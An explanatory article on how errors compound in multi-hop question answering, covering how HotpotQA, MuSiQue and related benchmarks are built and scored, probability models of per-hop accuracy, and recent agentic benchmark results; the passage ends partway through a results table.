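# Compounding errors in multi-hop question answering: what HotpotQA-style benchmarks show

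## What do HotpotQA and similar benchmarks ask, and how are answers marked?

In multi-hop question answering, a system must link two or more separate facts to answer a question. Each step that finds or derives one of those facts is a hop. Asking who wrote the play "Candida" takes one hop, but asking which country its author came from takes two, because the system has to identify Bernard Shaw before it can look up where he came from.

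Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. A team from Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University, the Mila institute and Google published the best-known one, HotpotQA, in 2018. Researchers still use it. For example, *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), which presents a way of running AI agents, includes tests on HotpotQA and a successor called MuSiQue.

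Researchers study such questions partly because they worry that errors compound. When a question needs four facts, a model has four chances to get one wrong, and a single mistake may be enough to spoil the answer. It is hard to judge how much this happens without knowing what the benchmarks ask and how researchers mark the answers.

### How HotpotQA works

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) illustrate *HOTPOTQA* with a question about the rock band Mother Love Bone. It asks for the former band of the member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. The reference answer is "Malfunkshun".

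The information needed to answer the question is in two Wikipedia paragraphs. According to the one on Mother Love Bone, the band's frontman, Andrew Wood, died days before the planned release of "Apple". The other is about "Return to Olympus", the only album by the band Malfunkshun, and lists Wood as that band's lead singer. The first hop answers the sub-question "Which member of Mother Love Bone died just before 'Apple' came out?", and the second answers "What was Andrew Wood's former band?" Wood is the bridge entity, which the original question leaves unnamed and the first hop must identify before the second can be answered. The simplest case of error propagation is a reader picking the wrong musician at the first hop and then looking for the wrong person's old band.

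To write many questions like this, Yang and colleagues took an October 2017 copy of English Wikipedia and collected the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every article. If article A links to article B, the subject of B can usually serve as a bridge between them. For example, Thom Yorke is the bridge in a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. Many links don't lead to good questions. Articles that link to the same country often have little in common, and crowd workers struggle to ask anything sensible about the internet protocol IPv4. The team therefore chose suitable bridge pages by hand from 591 categories of popular articles, and drew pairs of linked paragraphs only from those. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read each pair and wrote a question that required both paragraphs. They also marked the sentences that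 determine the answer, which the dataset calls supporting facts. The Malfunkshun question has five, two in one paragraph and three in the other.

Some HotpotQA questions, called comparison questions, have no bridge entity. To create them, the team drew two entities from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and asked workers to compare them. One example asks whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. A badly chosen comparison can be answered from one article. For example, anyone who reads that Iron Maiden is British can say which of Iron Maiden and AC/DC comes from the UK. Asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires both articles, so some comparison questions have yes-or-no answers. A blind guess on those is right about half the time. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) gives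 the overall mix as 80% bridge questions and 20% comparison questions.

The label "bridge question" covers more than chains, though. Yang and colleagues read 100 questions from the development and test sets and sorted them by the reasoning they require:

- 42 were chains like the Malfunkshun question
- 27 were comparisons
- 15 asked for an entity that fits two descriptions at once, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player with the nickname "The Cobra"
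- 6 asked about a property of something that a reader can infer through a bridge entity, such as the city of a military unit whose base the text locates
- 2 needed more than two supporting facts in some other way
- 8 were not multi-hop questions at all, because one paragraph was enough (6) or no answer existed (2)

The sample is small, but its proportions matter for studying compounding errors because the second hop clearly depends on the first in only roughly half the questions (the chains and the inferred properties). In a comparison question, the two lookups are independent, so a mistake in one can still ruin the answer but does not cause a mistake in the other.

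HotpotQA has 112,779 questions. Most published scores come from its development set of 7,405 questions, which contains only questions that the dataset team's own 2018 model could not answer with confidence. The benchmark has two settings. In the distractor setting, the model receives ten paragraphs in random order, two that it needs and eight distractors. The distractors come from a keyword search that uses the question as the query, so they tend to share its names and phrases. In the full wiki setting, the model must find the two paragraphs it needs among the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million in total.

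The full wiki setting is much harder than the distractor setting, mostly for bridge questions. The 2018 baseline model's token F1 (explained below; 100 is perfect) fell from 59.1 in the distractor setting to 30.4 in the full wiki setting on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to retrieval. A comparison question normally names both of its entities, so a search can find both articles straight away, whereas the Radiohead question doesn't contain the name "Thom Yorke".

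### Benchmarks with longer chains

HotpotQA's questions have two hops, so HotpotQA alone cannot show whether accuracy keeps declining as chains get longer. At most, researchers can use it to compare a two-hop question with its two sub-questions, which the original dataset doesn't include but a later add-on, HotpotQA-SubQ, supplies. Evidence on longer chains has to come from other benchmarks, of which these three are the most useful.

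| Benchmark | Year | Hops per question | Questions for evaluation | What the model reads | Intermediate answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2018 | 2 | 7,405 (development set) | 10 paragraphs, or all of Wikipedia | No |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2020 | 2 or 4 | 12,576 (development set) | 10 paragraphs | Yes, as linked facts |
| MuSiQue | 2021 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2,417 (development set) | 20 paragraphs | Yes, with sub-questions |
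| Omanic | 2026 | 4 | 967 | The question only | Yes, with sub-questions |

*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA. Its 192,606 questions were generated from templates, using Wikidata, a database of facts in the form "subject, relation, object", and the matching Wikipedia paragraphs. Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *CONRAG*, describe a type of question that merges two relations into one, so that a question about someone's paternal grandfather requires finding the father, the bridge entity, without ever mentioning him. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Locate Then Ask*, say the questions take two to four hops, while the MuSiQue team says they take either two or four. The second description fits the dataset's design better, because the four-hop questions are comparisons that need a bridge on each side,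 and the other types need two paragraphs. Since the longer questions also differ in kind from the shorter ones, 2WikiMultiHopQA is poorly suited to plotting accuracy against hop count.

*MuSiQue* does better on this count. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built its questions by joining single-hop questions from older datasets, and each one comes with its sub-questions, their answers and a supporting paragraph for every hop. A three-hop example asks what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died. He died in Belfast, which is in Northern Ireland, where people use the pound sterling. A four-hop example asks when Napoleon occupied the city where a certain woman's mother died, and identifies the woman only as the person who introduced the Louis XVI style at court. The reader has to get from the style to Marie Antoinette, then to her mother, Maria Theresa, then to Vienna,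 and finally to 1805.

Some MuSiQue questions branch rather than forming a single chain. In one, the solver must find when the first McDonald's opened in England, after identifying the restaurant from the word "McDonaldization" and the country from the village of Horndean. These two lookups are independent, and the last hop needs both. The question therefore has three hops, but its depth, meaning its longest chain of dependent hops, is two.

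A single average over MuSiQue is a poor measure of performance on long chains, because 1,252 of the 2,417 development questions have two hops, while 760 have three and 405 have four. To be useful, results have to be broken down by number of hops.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains only four-hop questions, so it can't be used to compare short chains with long ones. Every question comes with four sub-questions and their answers, so researchers can see where in the chain a model goes wrong. In one example, the model must find the author of "Candida" (Shaw), his country (Ireland), the number of different three-person committees that seven candidates can form (35), and the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). Each question includes at least one hop of arithmetic or counting. The model gets no paragraphs to read, so it must already know the facts.

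The committee calculation shows how the meaning of "hop" has widened. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) defines the number of hops as the number of texts a reader must combine, however many inferences that takes. By that definition the committee step isn't a hop, because it uses no document. Most recent work, including Omanic, counts any step that produces one needed fact. The wider definition is more convenient for studying errors, but "four-hop" scores on Omanic and MuSiQue measure rather different things.

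Gu and colleagues also list other benchmarks with more than two hops: CofCA and SynthWorlds (two to four), MoreHopQA (one to five) and FanOutQA (five to six). Their comparison puts the share of two-hop questions in MuSiQue at around 80%, but Trivedi and colleagues' own counts give 68% overall and 52% in the development set. It also marks MuSiQue as lacking step-by-step annotations, although the dataset includes them.

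### Four ways to mark an answer

Older question-answering models copied a short answer out of a paragraph, so a program could mark it by comparing it with the reference answer. Language models write sentences, and sometimes pages. Researchers commonly use four methods to decide whether such an answer is right.

After some light clean-up, exact match gives 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The code in PyTerrier, a software library for search experiments, follows the usual steps of putting everything in lower case, then removing punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and any extra spaces. "The Malfunkshun." therefore counts as an exact match for "Malfunkshun". The rule comes from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier benchmark whose questions need only one paragraph. If a question has several accepted answers, matching any one of them is enough. *Compositional Self-Improvement*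 (2026) still marks MuSiQue this way, against the dataset's official list of alternative names.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. After the same clean-up, the program splits both texts into words ("tokens") and counts the overlap:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the model's answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

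Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a model answering "President Barack Obama" when the reference is "Barack Obama". Two of the model's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the model's answer, so recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. HotpotQA's marking script, *hotpot evaluate v1*, makes one exception when the reference is "yes" or "no". Any answer other than that single word scores zero, so "No, they are not" scores zero when the reference is "no".

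Containment match, which some papers call cover exact match, scores a response 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Bänziger and colleagues use a version of it to check whether a response mentions the right bridge entities.

The fourth option is a model judge, a second language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. The term also covers models that do other jobs. Bänziger and colleagues, for example, had a language model pick the better of two responses on qualities such as comprehensiveness, which doesn't establish whether either response is correct.

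Suppose a model correctly answers the Mother Love Bone question with "The band was Malfunkshun". Clean-up removes "the" and leaves "band was malfunkshun", which doesn't equal "malfunkshun", so exact match gives 0. One of the three remaining words is in the reference, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. Containment match gives 1, and a competent judge accepts the answer. If the model instead writes "Pearl Jam, not Malfunkshun", the answer is wrong, but containment match still gives 1 because the answer contains the right name.

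| Model's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment match | Competent model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Accepts |
| The band was Malfunkshun | Yes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Accepts |
| Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun | Yes | 0 | 0.29 | 1 | Accepts |
| Pearl Jam, not Malfunkshun | No | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | Rejects |
| Pearl Jam | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rejects |

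Token F1 also does badly here, scoring the wrong fourth answer above the correct third one only because the third is wordier. Containment match has the opposite weakness, because a long answer passes even if it lists several candidates or considers the right name and then rejects it. The rule therefore gets more lenient as models write more. Very short references make this worse if the program matches bare characters, since "no" appears inside "know" and "17" inside "1917". A language model used as the judge avoids these problems but can make mistakes of its own.

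Omanic also has a multiple-choice version with four options. This avoids the wording problem, but a model choosing at random scores 25%.

In HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues also ask models to name the supporting facts, which are the sentences needed to reach the answer, and they score both tasks together with a joint F1. They multiply the precision of the answer by the precision of the chosen sentences, do the same for recall, and compute F1 from the two products. Their baseline in the distractor setting had an answer F1 of 58.3 on the development set, but a joint F1 of only 40.9. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) notes that the HotpotQA leaderboard ranks models by joint F1, so a model can rank above another that answers more questions correctly.

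People don't score 100 on these measures either. Trivedi and colleagues gave the same crowd workers 125 questions from each of three benchmarks, and the workers' answer F1 was 84.5 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. Some of the shortfall must be real mistakes, but some comes from differences in wording. In *SQuAD*, human answers matched a reference exactly 77.0% of the time but had an F1 of 86.8, and a typical mismatch was "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

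## What should happen to accuracy if every step can fail?

Take the Mother Love Bone question again. Suppose a model names the right musician 95% of the time and, given the right musician, finds the right former band 95% of the time. It gets both hops right in 0.95 × 0.95 of cases, or about 90%, and every extra hop multiplies the result by 0.95 again. If a model fails at each hop with probability e, and a failure at one hop has no bearing on the others, its chance of getting through k hops is

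(1 − e)^k

This is the simplest form of the independence baseline. When some hops are harder than others, the baseline is the product of the accuracies of all the hops.

| Accuracy per hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

Because 1 − e is never larger than exp(−e), the baseline is never larger than exp(−ek). The two are close when e is small (36% and 37% for 20 hops at 95% accuracy per hop), so the baseline depends roughly on the product of e and k. Twenty hops with a 5% error rate give about the same baseline accuracy as 100 hops with a 1% error rate.

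The curve is exponential, but for an accurate model its first few points lie almost on a straight line. At 95% accuracy per hop, the baseline gives 81% at four hops, and subtracting 5 points per hop gives 80%. HotpotQA stops at two hops and MuSiQue at four, so we can't learn much about the shape of the curve from an accurate model's scores on them.

Some researchers use the formula to summarize a model's performance in one number. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tests reasoning over growing numbers of sequential steps. On one set of its tasks, Claude's fitted accuracy was 86.3% per step. At that rate, the chance of success halves about every 4.7 steps, and Claude's measured accuracy fell below 50% at roughly that point.

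### Multiplying without independence

Independence is a strong assumption, but the multiplication doesn't need it. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all hops right) = P(hop 1 right) × P(hop 2 right, given hop 1 right) × … × P(hop k right, given all earlier hops right)

The probability that a chain of steps succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write it this way in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound*. This holds for any system, so in one sense errors always multiply. Experiments are needed to measure these probabilities and to test whether they match a model's accuracy when it answers the sub-questions one at a time.

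Wan and colleagues add that if every factor is at least 1 − ε, the chain succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε) to the power of its length. They call this a "Compounding Crisis", but the inequality is a lower bound on accuracy. It guarantees that a reliable model stays fairly reliable, and it can't show that any model's accuracy collapses.

Per-hop accuracies say little about the accuracy of the whole chain without an assumption about how failures are correlated across hops. With ten hops at 95% each, the chance of getting all ten right could be as low as 50%, if no question has more than one failure, or as high as 95%, if all the failures fall on the same questions. If failures are independent, the chance is about 60%.

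Error propagation pushes accuracy towards the top of that range. Suppose a model gets hop 1 right 90% of the time, always gets hop 2 right after a correct hop 1, and never gets it right after a wrong one. Each hop has an accuracy of 90%, and their product is 81%, yet the model gets both right 90% of the time, because it only fails hop 2 when it has already failed hop 1. If researchers ask the second sub-question separately, with the correct bridge entity filled in, they measure 100% for that hop, and the product is the correct 90%. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* makes the opposite claim, that true accuracy must fall faster than the formula predicts because an early error corrupts everything after it. That doesn't follow if p is each step's overall accuracy, since errors that cluster in the same attempts leave more attempts with no errors.

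The effect of a mistake on later steps matters more when the measure is total errors. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) gives limits on the total error in generated text, which grows in proportion to length if mistakes don't affect later steps, and with the square of length at worst. For a question with one short answer, a result below the baseline must have another cause, such as hops that are harder inside a chain even when every earlier hop is right.

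### Why a real curve can leave the baseline

Differences in difficulty between questions can by themselves greatly flatten the curve. Suppose a model has a per-hop accuracy of 100% on half the questions and 80% on the other half. The average is 90%, which gives a baseline of 0.9^10, or 35%, at ten hops. But the model answers all of the easy half and 0.8^10, or 11%, of the hard half, so it scores about 55%. As the number of hops grows, its score approaches 50% instead of zero.

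The questions a model still has right at a late hop are mostly the easy ones. In this example, the success rate among questions with no errors so far rises from 90% at the first hop to 98% at the tenth, though neither the questions nor the model has changed. A flattening accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a model corrects itself. Variation between the hops of a single question instead lowers accuracy below the figure calculated from the average hop. A question with one hop at 60% and one at 100% has a 60% chance of success, while squaring the 80% average gives 64%.

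Models can also repair mistakes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests modelling this as a system with two states, on track and off track. At each step a model on track goes wrong with probability e, and a model off track recovers with probability r. Solving this gives

P(on track after k steps) = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)^k

As the number of steps grows, the second term shrinks to zero and accuracy levels off at r/(e + r). With e = 10% and r = 20%, accuracy never falls below two thirds. Miranda proposes checking whether this formula or the plain exponential better fits systems that use an automatic checker, but reports no results yet.

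*THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) provides some evidence on repair in multi-hop question answering. Its pipeline, built on the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, checks after each hop that the retrieved text mentions the right entity, that the answer is the right type, and that the text supports it. If a check fails, the pipeline retries the hop, and if retries keep failing, it revises the whole plan. Replacing the planner with a single model that can't repair anything lowered exact match on MuSiQue by 20.1 points, from 48.5 to 28.4. But the planner also decides how to break up the question, and removing the pipeline's structured memory lowered exact match by almost as much (19.9 points), so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from losing repair.

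The quality of the checks limits how much retrying can help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a system that repeats each step until a check accepts the result or the attempts run out. More attempts make the system less likely to get stuck, but don't make the accepted results more reliable. By their theorem, guaranteeing 95% success over 20 steps requires that fewer than about 0.26% of accepted results be wrong, unless later steps can repair them.

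Guessing sets a floor on accuracy, such as 25% on Omanic's four-option version. A shortcut that works on a fixed share of questions has a similar effect, since its success rate doesn't depend on the number of hops.

The table below compares these cases, all with a 90% chance of getting the first hop right. In the last row, the error rate rises by 2 percentage points with each hop.

| Assumption | 2 hops | 4 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops |
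|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence baseline | 81% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| Half the questions at 100% per hop, half at 80% | 82% | 70% | 55% | 51% |
| 20% chance of repair at each hop | 83% | 75% | 68% | 67% |
| Guess among four options after a failure | 86% | 74% | 51% | 34% |
| Later hops are harder | 79% | 57% | 12% | under 1% |

At two hops, the five rows are within 7 points of each other, a smaller difference than a change in scoring rule can produce. At ten hops, they range from 12% to 68%.

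### Are long answers doomed?

A famous argument applies the baseline to text generation. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, basing each on the tokens before it. If every token has probability e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. At a 1% error rate, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time. Miranda traces the best-known version of the argument to a 2022 paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and calculates that the chance of a correct output halves about every 70 tokens at a 1% error rate and every 700 at 0.1%. Written reasoning on a multi-hop question can easily run to several hundred tokens.

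The online post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a supporter of LeCun's argument who gives a chess example. ChatGPT, analysing a game, writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. It then chooses later moves as if the capture had happened, and the analysis drifts into nonsense. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) raises the same worry, that a model cannot take back an early error.

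According to Miranda, the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from an error. In a 2024 interview discussed in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun conceded that independence is a strong assumption. The assumption that models never recover looks even weaker. One reply under the *Contra LeCun* post points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, notice, and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Since the model can't delete tokens, it makes the correction by writing that the previous line was wrong.

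Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a formal version of the compounding-error argument in which harmless paraphrases don't count as errors. The chance of an acceptable output falls at least exponentially with length if later tokens never undo an error and every token carries at least some fixed risk of a fatal one. The proof is useful mainly because it makes these two conditions explicit, and they are the ones critics of the argument reject. Majumdar also shows that a perfect checker that steps in from time to time would slow the decline.

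Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea that every token carries a similar risk. Most tokens in an answer are routine, like the "of" in "the capital of France". A few key tokens carry the facts and logical turns. If an answer of n tokens has k key ones, they propose

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non, the rate on the rest, shrinks towards zero as the text gives the model more to go on. The result then depends on how k grows. If k grows with the square root of n, accuracy falls more slowly than an exponential. If it grows with the logarithm of n, accuracy falls as a power of n, which is slower again. And if k stops growing, so does the damage.

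Arbuzov and colleagues' main evidence that key tokens are rare is a measurement by other researchers that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend heavily on distant context. But if that share is constant, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the answer, and accuracy still decays exponentially, only about eleven times slower. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token answer would be right 40% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 0.01% of the time. Slower growth in the number of key tokens is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured that number and the error rates on key and other tokens together on one benchmark.

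Their other evidence is also inconclusive. Sampling several answers and taking the most common one works well (it added 17.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems), and they argue that uniform errors can't explain why. But if a model succeeds 40% of the time and its failures scatter over many different wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common, even with uniform errors. So their reply is plausible, but their evidence doesn't establish it. For a multi-hop question, it also gives roughly (1 − e)^k again, with k counting hops instead of tokens, because the key tokens are mostly the names and numbers that the hops produce, and their number grows with the hops.

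A direct test of the exponential points to a faster decline instead. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, repetitive tasks without tools: shifting each letter of a string by one place, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The exponential fitted badly for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed near perfect on short problems, then collapsed at lengths from 7 to 344 steps. In their preferred fit, each extra step multiplies the error rate of every step by between 1.003 and 1.10. Mixed difficulty can't explain the faster decline, because it makes a curve flatter.

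These tasks differ from multi-hop questions. Every letter matters, so there are no routine tokens to lower the average risk of error, and no step requires finding a fact. The models also answered ten problems per reply, so each reply was about ten times the stated length. Still, the results show that departures from the exponential are not always gentle.

### A ceiling from information theory

Several researchers have tried to explain sudden drops like these. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that a model corrects its errors until a task's complexity passes a threshold, after which accuracy falls quickly. The paper's formula fits several tasks, but one of its assumptions failed for plain addition with one of the models. Wan and colleagues attribute the drops on multi-hop questions to a limit on how much information a model can put into one response.

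Information here means reduction of uncertainty, measured in bits. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a model has to identify one of 1,024 documents by asking yes-or-no questions. That takes 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one document. A question that splits the candidates evenly yields one bit, while one that is true of only a fifth of them yields about 0.72 bits on average. If a model has ten questions and asks one that splits the candidates this unevenly, it can no longer be sure of identifying the document.

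Wan and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

1. The information demand, β, is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once someone has the question and the documents.
2. The output capacity, C, is the entropy of the model's response, meaning the most information that the response can carry. A response of m tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most m × log₂ V bits.
3. A response can't remove more uncertainty than it carries, so at least β − C bits remain after the model has answered.
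4. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, links remaining uncertainty to mistakes. If a model is right with probability Acc and there are N possible answers, the uncertainty left is at most h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log₂(N − 1). Here h(Acc) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, which is never more than one bit.
5. Together these give h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log₂(N − 1) ≥ β − C. If all N answers are equally likely, so that β = log₂ N, this simplifies to Acc ≤ (C + 1)/β, with a maximum of 100%.

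With a capacity of 200 bits, the ceiling stays at 100% until demand reaches 201 bits. At 402 bits it is 50%, and at 804 it is 25%. Wan and colleagues call this the "accuracy cliff", but the ceiling starts to fall gently, and is still 91% when demand is a tenth above the limit. The steep fall with extra hops comes from a further assumption, that demand grows as

β = β₀ + α × L × γ^(h − 1)

where L is the length of the documents in tokens, h is the number of hops, and β₀, α and γ are constants to fit. If γ is 2, each extra hop doubles the part of the demand that comes from the documents. Wan and colleagues assume this form and don't derive it from the theorem.

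The theorem is sound, but it hardly applies to the questions they tested. Their documents contain everything needed to work out the answer, so the question and documents together leave no uncertainty. Demand is therefore zero, and the accuracy ceiling is 100% however many hops there are. Majumdar's framework has the same consequence for any task whose input determines the output. Wan and colleagues reply, in effect, that look-alike distractors make many candidates nearly equally plausible. But that describes a reader who hasn't managed to work out the answer, while entropy measures the uncertainty the text leaves, however hard the text is to use.

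The fitted demand is also too large. A 10,000-token context can hold at most 10,000 different one-token names, and choosing among them takes about 13 bits, which a few tokens can carry. Yet the formula gives a demand of about 895 bits for four-hop questions at that length when the model uses chain of thought. "Demand" and "capacity" in the experiments are best read as fitted numbers for how hard a task is and how well a method handles it.

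The experiments are informative even so. Wan and colleagues generated 7,200 questions about fictitious people and companies, with one to four hops and contexts from 500 to 10,000 tokens. They placed the facts out of order among similar-looking false leads and padding, and tested two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model from Alibaba. These are token F1 scores for the larger one, Qwen3-14B, on a scale from 0 to 1:

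| Hops | Direct answer, 500 tokens | Direct answer, 10,000 tokens | Chain of thought, 500 tokens | Chain of thought, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

With chain of thought and a short context, the model was almost as accurate at four hops as at one. In the long context, it scored 0.96 at one hop and 0.09 at four. If each hop had succeeded independently at the one-hop rate, the four-hop score would have been about 0.85. Some of the drop may be due to look-alike distractors. Their number increased with each extra hop by 60% of the one-hop number, so a four-hop question had 2.8 times as many as a one-hop question.

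The fitted curves track the chain-of-thought scores closely, with an average error of 0.03, and the direct-answer scores less well (0.10). But each curve has four adjustable constants fitted to only 24 points, and it doesn't work as a ceiling, since it gives a maximum of 0.64 for two hops at 10,000 tokens with chain of thought, where the model scored 0.76. According to the appendix, compounding comes mainly from noise rather than depth, because γ falls to about 1 without distractors. But the row of results used to support this is labeled "w/o D.", which the main text defines as "without decomposition", so the experiment doesn't seem to have removed the distractors.

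Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy, InfoQA, which asks the model one sub-question per call, writes the answer into the remaining question, and discards the earlier reasoning. On questions with two to four hops, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.86 with InfoQA and 0.73 with chain of thought in a single response. The gain was largest on four-hop questions with 8,000 tokens of context, where the score rose from 0.17 to 0.69. The capacity theory could explain this, but so could simpler explanations, such as a model finding one fact in a cluttered text more easily than four. At 10,000 tokens, InfoQA scored 0.96 on one-hop questions and only 0.30 on four-hop ones, so splitting the work into separate calls did not bring the model up to the baseline either.

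## How much does accuracy fall as questions need more hops?

Wan and colleagues measured steep falls in accuracy on two small models reading invented documents. Much stronger models also lose accuracy on longer questions in tasks closer to an office analyst's work. For *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) built a "data room", a folder of synthetic finance and insurance documents such as credit memos, committee minutes and investment mandates. One flagship model from each of six companies then answered 41 questions about it, working as an agent that used software tools to search the folder and open files.

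One of the two-hop questions asks who wrote the memo that an investment committee relied on at its July meeting. A five-hop question starts from a sanctions notice and asks who must unwind the affected trade. The model has to discover that the sanctioned company owns one of the firm's trading partners, then find out who is responsible under the investment mandate. Eight questions have two hops, nine have three, 17 have four and seven have five. Sánchez calls these hop counts "declared" because they come from how the documents were designed, and nobody has proved that every hop is necessary.

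Each model answered every question three times in each of two conditions. The folder held only the documents relevant to the answers in the "clean" condition and all the documents in the "buried" condition. Sánchez marked a response correct if it contained the expected answer, with some tolerance for numbers. A later audit found that some correct answers were marked wrong under this rule because they were worded unexpectedly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, clean first and buried second.

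| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 100 / 100 | 93 / 78 | 76 / 75 | 67 / 67 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 100 / 100 | 96 / 81 | 90 / 68 | 67 / 71 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 100 / 96 | 96 / 89 | 82 / 75 | 86 / 67 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 100 / 96 | 96 / 85 | 84 / 67 | 67 / 52 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 100 / 92 | 89 / 70 | 88 / 67 | 57 / 38 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 100 / 100 | 85 / 74 | 85 / 73 | 55 / 48 |
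| Average | 100 / 97 | 92 / 80 | 84 / 70 | 66 / 57 |

In the clean condition, all 143 scored answers to two-hop questions were correct. At five hops, the six models scored between 55% and 86%. In the buried condition, they scored at least 92% at two hops and between 38% and 71% at five.

The clean averages fall faster than they would if per-hop accuracy stayed the same. If every hop in a question had the same chance of success, models would need to get about 97% of hops right to match the three-hop average, 96% to match the four-hop average, and only 92% to match the five-hop average. But the questions differ at each length, and the longer ones may contain harder hops.

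### How far to trust the last point

The five-hop scores come from seven questions, each run three times. If a model gets one more question right in all three runs instead of wrong in all three, its score rises by 14 points. Three of the six models scored 67% in the clean condition, or 14 correct answers out of 21. If the 21 answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 83%. But a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again, so the answers aren't independent. If the three runs always agreed, there would be only seven independent results, and the interval would run from about 32% to 89%.

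Averaging over six models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because the models tend to miss the same questions. Sánchez measured an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs of models in the buried condition, or 0.21 under a more lenient provisional marking. Two of the 41 questions also conflict with their source documents. If either has five hops, it accounts for a seventh of the evidence at that length.

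Accuracy doesn't always fall with each added hop, either. Fable 5 did slightly better at five hops than at four in the buried condition (71% against 68%), and so did GLM-5.3 in the clean condition (86% against 82%). Neither reversal means much, since a single question could undo it. The general decline is more believable than any one model's curve because it appears in both conditions, and the drop from two hops to four rests on 25 questions, compared with only seven at five hops.

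A smaller test in the same study shows that the difficulty of a particular hop can outweigh the number of hops. Sánchez asked six models, five of them from the data-room panel, to read values from pictures of charts and tables, using 34 one-hop and 68 two-hop items. Five models got every one-hop item right and between 91% and 96% of the two-hop items. The sixth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, got 68% of the one-hop items and 93% of the two-hop items right.

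### Searching papers and calling tools

The data room is a small test, but two larger ones from 2026 also require models to find the facts for themselves. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHop*, wrote 1,011 questions about computer-science papers. A model starts from one paper and has to follow citations to one or two others, read the relevant sections, and choose among four answers. At depth 1 the starting paper cites the target paper directly. At depth 2 the route passes through a paper in between, which works like a bridge entity. Park and colleagues tested 19 models and broke down the accuracy of three of them by depth and number of target papers:

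| Model | One target, depth 1 (90 questions) | One target, depth 2 (478) | Two targets, depth 1 (396) | Two targets, depth 2 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 codex | 94% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 73% | 54% | 57% | 49% |
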